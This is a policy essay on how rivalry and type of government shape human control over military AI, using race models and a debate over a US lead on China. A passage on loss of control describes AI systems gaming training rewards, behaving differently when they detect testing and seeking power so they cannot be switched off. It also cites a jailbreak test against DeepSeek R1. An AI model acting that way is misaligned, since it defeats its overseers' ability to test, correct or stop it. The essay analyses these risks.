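Replacing soldiers with machines also leaves fewer witnesses to a war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect that journalists and civilian officials will find it harder to see what happens on the battlefield, including war crimes. An elected leader who sends machines to avoid blame for casualties may therefore weaken public accountability for everything else the machines do.

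### What a ruler believes

A ruler who keeps every important decision also has to be well informed, which is difficult when subordinates hide bad news. In the 2022 essay *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI can make this problem worse. Software that learns from a society where people hide their opinions will reproduce the false picture, even though machine learning seems to offer autocrats a way to find out whether their subjects like what they are doing (Foreign Affairs, 2022). The ruler may trust that picture more because it came from a computer. The essay also argues that AI can spread disinformation and entrench existing biases in democracies, but critics there have more chance to point out the errors.

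Lim applies a similar argument to the PLA. Officers who have watched superiors disappear in a purge may overstate their units' readiness, and decision-support software that uses readiness reports, supply records and personnel files will then give bad advice. The Central Military Commission knows that units falsify reports, and it warned against "fabricated training results" in new disciplinary regulations in late 2025. Yet Lim found no article in the *PLA Daily* that connected pressure to misreport with the data that military AI needs. Many officers may see the connection but be unable to publish it.

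The danger is greatest for systems that would replace commanders' judgement, which are the ones a distrustful ruler might want most. It is much smaller for software that works mainly from sensors, such as a program that tracks submarines by sound, because that software does not depend on an officer's honesty about training.

Tight command control can coexist with poor technical control and no public accountability. Suppose only the president can authorise a missile attack on a neighbour, and planning software rates the country's own air defences as strong because their commanders said so. The president gives the order through the proper channel, and every officer obeys. The attack goes ahead on a false forecast because the air-defence crews, who knew better, did not tell the president and no newspaper was free to print what they knew.

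## The case that rivalry matters more than the type of government

A democracy and an autocracy that expect to fight each other share some problems. Each has to guess what the other is building, and each could suffer badly if its new weapons arrived a year late or reacted a second too slowly. Some researchers therefore expect the degree of human control a state keeps over its weapons to depend more on competition than on its form of government. If so, two rivals with very different constitutions might adopt similar rules.

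### The security dilemma

Suppose a state puts autonomous interceptors along its border only to protect its cities. Its neighbour has relied on missiles to deter an invasion, and now worries they will not get through. It builds more of them and shortens the time its crews need to launch. The first state knows its interceptors were defensive, so it takes the build-up as a sign of hostile plans and adds attack drones. Both states are now less safe, although neither wanted a war. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

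Autonomous weapons probably make the dilemma worse. A satellite can count missile launchers but cannot show whether a drone needs a person's approval before it fires, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. A state that does require approval will have trouble proving it, and a cautious rival will plan for the possibility that it doesn't.

Competition can loosen human control both before and during a war. A government in a hurry to develop a system may cut testing. In combat, a commander who fears a faster enemy may let the software fire without human approval.

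### Less time to test

According to Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, many politicians and defence planners in the United States and China believe that the winner of the AI race will secure global dominance. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the time and computing power used for safety work an "alignment tax" and argues that both countries are keeping it as low as they can. When an investment is risky and uncertain, investors normally gain by waiting to learn more, but in a race the fear of coming second discourages waiting. Tan's evidence includes the closure of safety teams at major AI laboratories, but companies made those decisions, so they are weak evidence of what either government wanted.

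Democracies have hurried dangerous technology into use before. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points out that the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, and that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Some of those deaths would have happened anyway, because the country was training so many pilots. Still, an elected government would probably not accept such losses in peacetime.

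In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects haste to be most dangerous when officials are enthusiastic enough to field an algorithm that still has serious safety problems. The danger is smaller when an algorithm is plainly not ready, because soldiers will refuse to rely on it, and when engineers improve it quickly, because it will cause fewer accidents.

### When approval takes too long

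The Patriot is one of several defensive weapons that can act faster than a person. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes a system on armoured vehicles that detects an incoming rocket-propelled grenade and fires a countermeasure before the crew knows about the attack. US Navy ships with the Aegis combat system have an "Auto-Special" mode, in which software shoots down incoming warheads according to rules people wrote beforehand. If the crew had to approve each shot, they would often respond too late to save the vehicle or ship.

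Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* extends the concern to autonomous weapons in general. *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, an outline of a talk on the same subject from the research centre GovAI, says these weapons could affect arms races and crises because they operate faster and reduce human control over battlefield choices. The two features are connected because the person is often the slowest part of the system. If an officer on one ship needs eight seconds to approve each shot and twenty drones approach within a minute, the officer can approve shots at only seven of them. An enemy ship whose software fires as soon as it identifies a target avoids this delay. The first ship would be at a disadvantage under any type of government.

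Handing the decision to software does not guarantee an advantage. At a seminar described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warned that a country fighting at machine speed could win or lose a conflict faster. Leaders of nuclear-armed states may therefore fear that a conventional war will be over before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or give commanders advance authority to fire. Horowitz adds that leaders' beliefs about the speed of war matter more here than its actual speed.

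The pressure is probably not equally strong everywhere. Software that detects a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. States with nuclear weapons already plan for sudden conventional defeat. A few seconds matter a great deal to a ship under attack but hardly at all to officers compiling next week's target list, who can't easily cite the speed of the enemy's missiles as a reason to stop checking the list properly.

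Horowitz expects nuclear-armed states to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident in their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. By this reasoning, an autocracy with well-hidden submarines should automate less than a democracy whose few missiles an enemy could destroy. Horowitz thinks that Russia may be interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States, and that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be similarly tempted. These cases cannot show whether vulnerability or type of government matters more, because Russia and North Korea are authoritarian as well as vulnerable. According to Blair, American commanders held advance authority, which is more useful evidence because it shows a vulnerable democracy loosening central control.

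### A game with two states

The effect of haste is easier to see in a simple game. Two states are developing the same technology, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If only one is fast, it wins. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning. A careful winner causes no harm, but a fast winner causes a disaster with probability *d*. A state gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is how much worse a state finds its rival's victory than its own.

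If both states are careful, each can expect 1 − *e*/2, halfway between winning and losing. A state that is fast against a careful rival is sure to win, but its win has a chance *d* of ending in disaster, so it can expect 1 − *d*. Being fast against a careful rival is therefore better only if *d* is below *e*/2. Against a fast rival, being fast is always better, because it gives the state a chance of winning and the risk of disaster is the same whichever state wins.

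With *e* at 0.8, the outcomes for one state are as follows.

| Choices | Expected value if *d* = 0.1 | Expected value if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Careful against a fast rival | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Both fast | 0.54 | 0.3 |

When *d* is 0.1, each state does better by being fast whatever the other does, so both are fast and get 0.54, although both would get 0.6 if they were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a state that is certain its rival will be careful can get 0.9 by being fast. The two could still agree to be careful, but only if something, such as inspections backed by penalties, made cheating the worse choice.

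When *d* is 0.5, a state that expects its rival to be careful gets 0.6 from care and 0.5 from haste, so mutual care is stable. Mutual haste is also stable, because a state that expects haste does better by being hasty too. A state should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two in three. If *d* rises to 0.9, that threshold falls to about 7 percent. A more dangerous technology can therefore make restraint easier, provided that leaders know how dangerous it is.

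Disagreements about whether countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, are often about which of these games the countries are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author, presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it. They argue that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. They also think racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In the small game, their first two objections correspond to a higher *d* and a lower *e*, and either change could make mutual care stable.

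A real contest lasts for years, so each side can watch the other and change its speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour. In a middle range, racing and restraint can both be equilibria. If the risk is high, endless racing is not an equilibrium, unlike in the small game, where mutual haste is always stable. A firm that pauses can partly rely on its rival's wish to avoid a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. However, the model assumes that the firms know how far safety research has got, whereas governments would have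 to agree on this, at least roughly.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), lets teams choose any level of safety, instead of only careful or fast. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The values of winning, losing and disaster are the same as in the game above.

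If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same level of safety, *s*. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one in *n* races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

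Under this formula, teams take less care when enmity is higher or when there are more of them. They take more care when *μ* is large, because skill then matters much more than cutting corners. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, both choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. With five teams and the same enmity and *μ*, they choose a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

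More surprisingly, knowledge can increase the danger. In the two-team example, the risk rises from zero to one in three if each team learns its own capability, and to about 42 percent if both teams learn both capabilities. Suppose the teams can see that the leader is ahead by only 0.1. If the leader chose complete safety, the second team could overtake it by taking a small risk. To stay in front, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1, the gap divided by *e*, and the chance of disaster becomes 90 percent. A team has much less reason to take risks if it cannot see how close the race is. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

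Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model. In the two-team example with full information, reducing enmity (*e*) to 0.5 lowers the risk from about 42 to 23 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggested doing this by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

### What rivals know about each other

The finding about information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied states competing over a dangerous military technology and allowed the link between performance and victory to vary. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is usually less risky than private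 information, except in highly decisive races, where even a small lead makes victory much more likely.

Information about a rival's capabilities can also have a different effect from information about its conduct. A state may speed up to stay ahead if it learns that its rival is six months behind, but may feel able to stop if it learns that its rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines information about conduct, using a model of two firms that can each permanently stop development. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops the technology beyond a definite limit. If this information arrives very slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops first cannot expect its rival to follow in time.

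The outcome also depends on trust. If a firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be reckless and never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. Better monitoring can then do harm, because a firm that would quickly learn that its rival had stopped may prefer to wait for that. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that a pause by every competitor would be better for the world but that enforcing such an agreement was very hard.

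### Leaders and laggards

Stafford and colleagues model a competition between two states that gain knowledge of a technology over time, partly by luck. One state may start ahead. At each stage, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most capable version it can build. Using the most capable version makes a state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

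A close race can be less dangerous than one with a wider gap. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it barely understands. The leader may then take more risks too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. In that situation, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a safer version.

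Safety research can also backfire. A state may avoid its most powerful weapon because the weapon is too unreliable, then field it after engineers make it somewhat safer. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. An army that would never release a drone that misidentifies one target in five might release one that misidentifies one in twenty, and so kill more people by mistake than before. But when enmity is so high that states would use the dangerous version anyway, making it safer reduces the risk.

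In this model, greater enmity never makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues contrast Britain, which would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon, with Russia, which might. The type of government still matters indirectly, because democracies may find each other's victories easier to accept. But enmity does not depend only on the type of government, since the Soviet Union and China were hostile to each other even though both were communist.

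A leader might also offer a laggard something in return for not racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when being first is very valuable, whether it does depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### Competition between companies

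Companies build much of the most advanced AI, so some models published in 2026 concern firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. With enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. They do so because, as Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The small game has the same feature, since a player facing a fast rival always does better by hurrying.

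Competitors are tempted to hurry both because they want to come first and because each bears only a share of the harm its speed could cause. Gan (2026) tries to separate these causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. On average, the wish to come first explains 65 percent of the difference in risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, that share falls to 44 percent.

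Gan took several of these inputs from a scenario and presents them as illustrations, so the percentages are not forecasts. The split is still useful for thinking about states, since even two friendly governments might take too many risks with a technology whose accidents would mostly harm other countries.

The models differ on how much one cautious competitor can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down only partly, and a single laboratory's restraint has much less effect than a rule that applies to every laboratory. A state considering unilateral restraint would probably first want to know whether its rival was racing out of fear or ambition, which it can't learn from either model.

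Pressure to loosen control can also arise when no one is racing to reach a goal first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking the result is falling much more slowly because checking takes human time. It then becomes rational for each user to deploy unchecked systems, even though everyone bears some of the risk. A state faces a similar temptation if its software can propose a thousand targets a day but its officers can properly examine only fifty. If the state keeps to its officers' standards, it must leave 950 proposals unused, which is harder to accept when an enemy is using every target its own software proposes.

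### Safety does not always cost speed

The trade-off between safety and speed is an assumption in nearly all these models, so they are not evidence that it exists. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, safe developers pay an extra cost and progress more slowly by definition. The assumption is doubtful for many weapons. Horowitz argues that militaries want systems that work, and that a system with large safety flaws does not work well. Early accidents can also turn an organisation against a technology and delay it for years. If a drone has a fault that makes it attack its own side's trucks, tests that reveal the fault may get a usable drone to the front sooner.

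Slowing down may also add less time than expected. In Gan's main example, a laboratory that halves the share of its computing power devoted to making models more capable takes about 22 months instead of 18, because total computing power keeps growing. But delay can increase risk if the danger comes mainly from having a risky system in use and the extra months add little useful knowledge, because a slower developer is exposed to that danger for longer.

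The trade-off looks much more real for some kinds of control than for others. Technical control often makes a weapon more effective, so an army in a race has its own reasons to want it. Requiring a senior officer's approval protects command control but can delay action in battle by seconds or minutes. Public accountability may delay a programme by months, since a legislature needs time to examine it and a court may stop it, and neither makes the weapon more accurate. If rivalry loosens control, it will probably weaken accountability and human approval before it weakens basic reliability.

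### The winner may not take all

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be powerful enough to transform the world. Very few weapons are that powerful. An army that fields a better autonomous drone may have an advantage for a few months, until the enemy copies or counters it. Some researchers doubt that the contest over advanced AI has a finish line at all.

In the small game, if losing is only slightly worse than winning, with *e* at 0.2, haste is the better choice against a careful rival only when the chance of disaster is below 10 percent. The choice also depends on how reliably the faster state wins. If *e* is 0.8 but a fast state beats a careful one only 60 percent of the time, haste is better against a careful rival only when the chance of disaster is below about 13 percent, rather than 40 percent. With *d* at 0.2, care is then slightly better even against a fast rival,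 because a careful state can still win and prevent the disaster.

But rivals can race even when there is no single winner. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* earn more when their own technology improves and less when their rival's does, and they still race when the risk is low. That seems closer to ordinary military competition, in which each side expects a long series of small advantages. Militaries also have reason to delegate decisions to software for speed when the stakes are smaller. The crew of a ship under attack will want the software to fire even if the battle won't affect the future of the world.

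### States do not act as one mind

The models also treat each state as a single player that knows the risks and wants what is best for itself. In practice, decision-makers may disagree. Horowitz expects some tension between governments that want to adopt AI quickly, because they expect wars to be fought at machine speed, and armed forces that hesitate to rely on unproven technology. A rival's progress might therefore worry politicians more than generals. Even if two governments both preferred to slow down, company laboratories in each country would still compete with each other unless the government stopped them.

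The type of government matters again because it affects what leaders know and what they personally stand to lose. Suppose the real chance of disaster is 50 percent, but subordinates who fear the ruler report that it is 10 percent. The ruler concludes that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma and rushes, even if the rival can be trusted to be careful. Leaders who knew the real risk could have chosen to be careful along with their rival.

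A ruler's interests may also differ from the country's. An autocrat who expects to lose power, and perhaps be killed, after a defeat might have an enmity of nearly 1 when the country's is 0.8. If the chance of disaster is 45 percent and the rival is careful, the country would do better to be careful too, but the autocrat would choose haste. An elected leader might make the same choice to avoid losing the next election, though losing an election is usually much less dangerous than losing power as a dictator.

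## The case for a democratic lead, and its critics

The race models require someone to choose a number for enmity. Many American officials and AI executives would choose a high one, because they think an authoritarian victory in AI would be much worse than a democratic one. They want democracies to stay ahead, preferably by a long way. They argue that somebody will build very powerful AI regardless, and that an authoritarian government would put it to worse use. They also expect a large lead to leave more time for safety work. Critics dispute each of these claims, and some doubt that the United States and China are racing at all.

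### If one country stops, another may continue

President Trump put the case briefly in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this as an example of how American leaders now talk. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects statements from the year before. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. A month later, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030."

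In a November 2026 essay that Lifland quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Amodei called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." On this view, if American companies stopped, Chinese ones would carry on and the world would get the same technology from a worse government.

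This is a good argument against stopping alone, but most people who want a pause want China to pause too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that even Pause AI, which it calls the most extreme organisation in the debate, mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause first to show it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want it to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

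Anthropic's account of Chinese AI also weakens the claim that China would carry on as before during an American pause. *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling American chips, using them remotely in foreign data centres, and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If Chinese laboratories depend this much on copying, an American pause would slow them too, because they would soon have nothing newer to copy. They have excellent researchers and would not stop, but they might take much longer to reach a capability that nobody had demonstrated.

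### What an authoritarian winner could do

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" with a population of 100 million. A government could put 10 million of them to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on intelligence, and so on. Amodei thinks a country just three years behind in AI might fare like medieval swordsmen against Marines from the Second World War.

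The winner could also use AI against its own citizens. Anthropic extends the refusing-soldier argument to all the people who carry out surveillance and punishment for an authoritarian state. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in January 2026, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised. Anthropic also gives the recent example of its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, it argues, the Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the weaknesses.

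Unlike medieval swordsmen, however, some countries that fall behind in AI would have nuclear weapons. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks, while the attacker cannot rehearse under real conditions. Even a state with an enormous lead in AI therefore could not safely invade a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, both the fear of conquest and the hope of a decisive victory are exaggerated. His argument does not apply to people living under the winning government, or to countries without nuclear weapons.

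Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator inside the United States. In the same essay where he calls for leadership by democracies, Amodei proposes safeguards against this danger. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and perhaps give judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" for the rest. Countries that wanted to join his proposed coalition of democracies would need similar safeguards. Amodei also counts AI companies, including Anthropic, among the dangers. The claim that a democratic winner would be better therefore depends on public accountability surviving the technology, and an elected government that refused such safeguards would weaken that claim.

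### Time for safety work

Anthropic thinks American policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that in a close race, companies would release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks Chinese laboratories take less care. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would gain from the restrictions it wants, but the US government ran the DeepSeek test.

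The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Armstrong and colleagues' race model offers some support, since in it a leader who is far enough ahead can take full safety precautions and still win. But a leader may also use its lead to get further ahead. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance", and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that it cares whether a superintelligence would do what people want. Anthropic hopes for a future in which American companies keep releasing much more capable models and their lead keeps growing, and it describes no point at which anyone slows down.

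Competition inside the United States makes it harder to use a lead over China for safety work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the best American laboratory is nine months ahead of its best Chinese competitor but only two months ahead of another American one. It can delay for two months to do extra safety work before it loses first place. It could use all nine only if the government made every American laboratory wait, which is unlikely under an administration that thinks regulation could make the United States lose to China.

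The lead might also be much too short. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make a superintelligent AI safe. Anthropic's proposed 12 to 24 months would be enough if they needed one more year, but if they needed ten, no lead that anybody has proposed would be long enough, and the United States would need an agreement with China.

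### A rival that fears permanent defeat

If Chinese leaders accepted Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen, they would have a strong reason to spend more, steal more or take greater risks, as the laggard does in some of the race models. They might even attack. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another paper in the collection, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. That state could start a war because it had misjudged its rival's progress. Brundage finds little reassurance in the Cold War, because the superpowers had decades to work out how to deter each other, while AI could change the balance in weeks or months.

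Rendall and colleagues are less sure that fear would lead to an attack. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Sabotaging a rival's programme might not work, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A large share of the world's advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where the two countries could already end up fighting.

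Anthropic thinks an overwhelming American lead would deter aggression and give Washington more influence over Beijing, including on safety. That is plausible once the lead is secure, but the period when the gap is opening is probably more dangerous, because the country falling behind can still act to prevent it. Tighter export controls would open the gap, and Beijing would find it hard to see them as anything but an attempt to keep China behind.

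If the United States speeds up AI development to gain a lead, China seems much more likely to speed up too than to go to war. That response would be enough to damage the case for a democratic lead, because it would erase the lead the United States was trying to create.

### An AI that neither side controls

In the triple-risk paper, Rendall and two co-authors who had already argued in 2025 against racing to AGI warn that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, carries three dangers. The United States could lose, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the technology. They think international relations theorists have long understood the first two dangers but mostly ignored the third.

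Engineers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and a capable system may find ways to earn the reward without doing what the engineers want. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour during training, so a system might act differently once it is in use, especially if it can tell when people are testing it, as current models often can. Whatever its goals, a superintelligence would be more likely to achieve them if it had more power and nobody could switch it off. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time to solve these problems, takes people and money away from them, and makes governments more secretive.

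The risk that the winner loses control of its AI matters even to someone who badly wants America to win. Suppose that hurrying would raise America's chance of being first from 60 to 80 percent, but would also raise the chance that the winner loses control from 10 to 40 percent. The chance of a superintelligence under American control would then fall from 54 to 48 percent. Even someone who thought Chinese control was as bad as no control would prefer not to hurry. If hurrying had a small enough effect on safety, the same person would prefer to race, so the choice depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows.

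Brundage thinks competition is already leading companies to cut corners. In 2025 the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if other companies did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months in the past, but by 2025 outside testers often got only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change.

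The size of the danger is very uncertain. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine, and cite a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either way.

They also suggest that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, which supporters of a democratic lead could accept. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks on its nuclear weapons. A country that found a way to make advanced AI safe could share that too. But some safety methods may also make a model more useful, and the leading country would be reluctant to share those.

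### A shorter period of uncertainty

In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds. She argues that the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. This uncertainty worsens the security dilemma, and the longer it lasts, the more chances governments have to make a disastrous mistake.

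Kreps therefore thinks it could be safer for AGI to arrive quickly, provided governments can follow one another's progress through published evaluations and estimates of computing power. AGI might also reduce misunderstandings. A government considering a blockade, for example, could use it to simulate how the other side would react. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on which actions were most likely to start a war.

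The early nuclear age, Kreps's example of dangerous uncertainty, may fit the argument badly. The crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba all came after the United States had the bomb, so the bomb's arrival did not end the uncertainty. Kreps could answer that AGI, unlike the bomb, can make forecasts. But governments would have to trust those forecasts, and Kreps admits that errors in them could cause an escalation.

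Brundage sees the speed itself as the danger. It could lead to a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can step in, as trading programs did in the stock market's flash crash of 2010. The collection's editors say the disagreement probably depends on how competition affects companies and governments, including whether it makes them less open. Kreps concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress while its rival hides, and that authoritarian states may prefer to hide. That makes the fast but open race Kreps has in mind hard to arrange.

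The two also start from very different forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and hurrying would barely shorten it. Kreps's argument also supports speed more than a democratic lead, since it would apply equally if China reached AGI first.

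### Whether it is an arms race

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI does not meet the usual tests for an arms race, in which rivals respond to each other by expanding their forces or military spending unusually fast. He thought military AI made up far too little of defence budgets to qualify. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like the computer than the battleship, and armies can adopt it as part of ordinary modernisation. Scharre still worried that armies that believed they were in a race would cut corners on testing. The spending test is less informative now because private companies pay for most of the data centres behind frontier AI.

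The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote him calling that story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and they agree that Chinese leaders do not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if they were trying to get there first. They point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have better information than the public and a financial interest in the threat. They also fear that the story could come true if it persuades Beijing to join the race.

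Chinese leaders do talk about competition in AI more broadly. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and urging officials to master advanced chips and basic software. In 2018 Xi had called on China to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies. These statements are compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, because a government can want the best chips, factories and drones without planning to build a superintelligence. Outsiders see very little of how Beijing makes decisions.

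Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that the stakes are real whatever people call the competition. Anthropic itself thinks "race" is misleading because it suggests a finish line and a permanent winner. But it cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also says the People's Liberation Army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. An army facing one of those swarms would need a defence even if Scharre is right about the definition.

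Whether the competition has a finish line does matter for safety, though. A three-month delay for extra testing matters little if the competition will go on for decades, but it could matter a great deal if 2026 decides the outcome. Anthropic denies that there is a finish line, but it needs something close to one to justify its urgency. It hopes to "lock in" a lead and thinks people will probably look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity".

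### The race as an argument against regulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, focuses more on how politicians and companies use the idea of a race than on whether the race is real. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which its supporters said was necessary to beat China, though it did not become law. Senator Ted Cruz said the United States should "outrace them in innovation" instead of adopting European-style rules. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that each month of extra speed helps national security more than any risk reduction that oversight could bring.

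The sacrifice makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down substantially, and the lead adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. On one popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had roughly ten times as much computing power. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These figures probably exaggerate how far China caught up, because two models that both score near the top of an old test can still differ a lot on harder work. Even so, Amodei more recently estimated the lead at 6 to 12 months, which is far from permanent.

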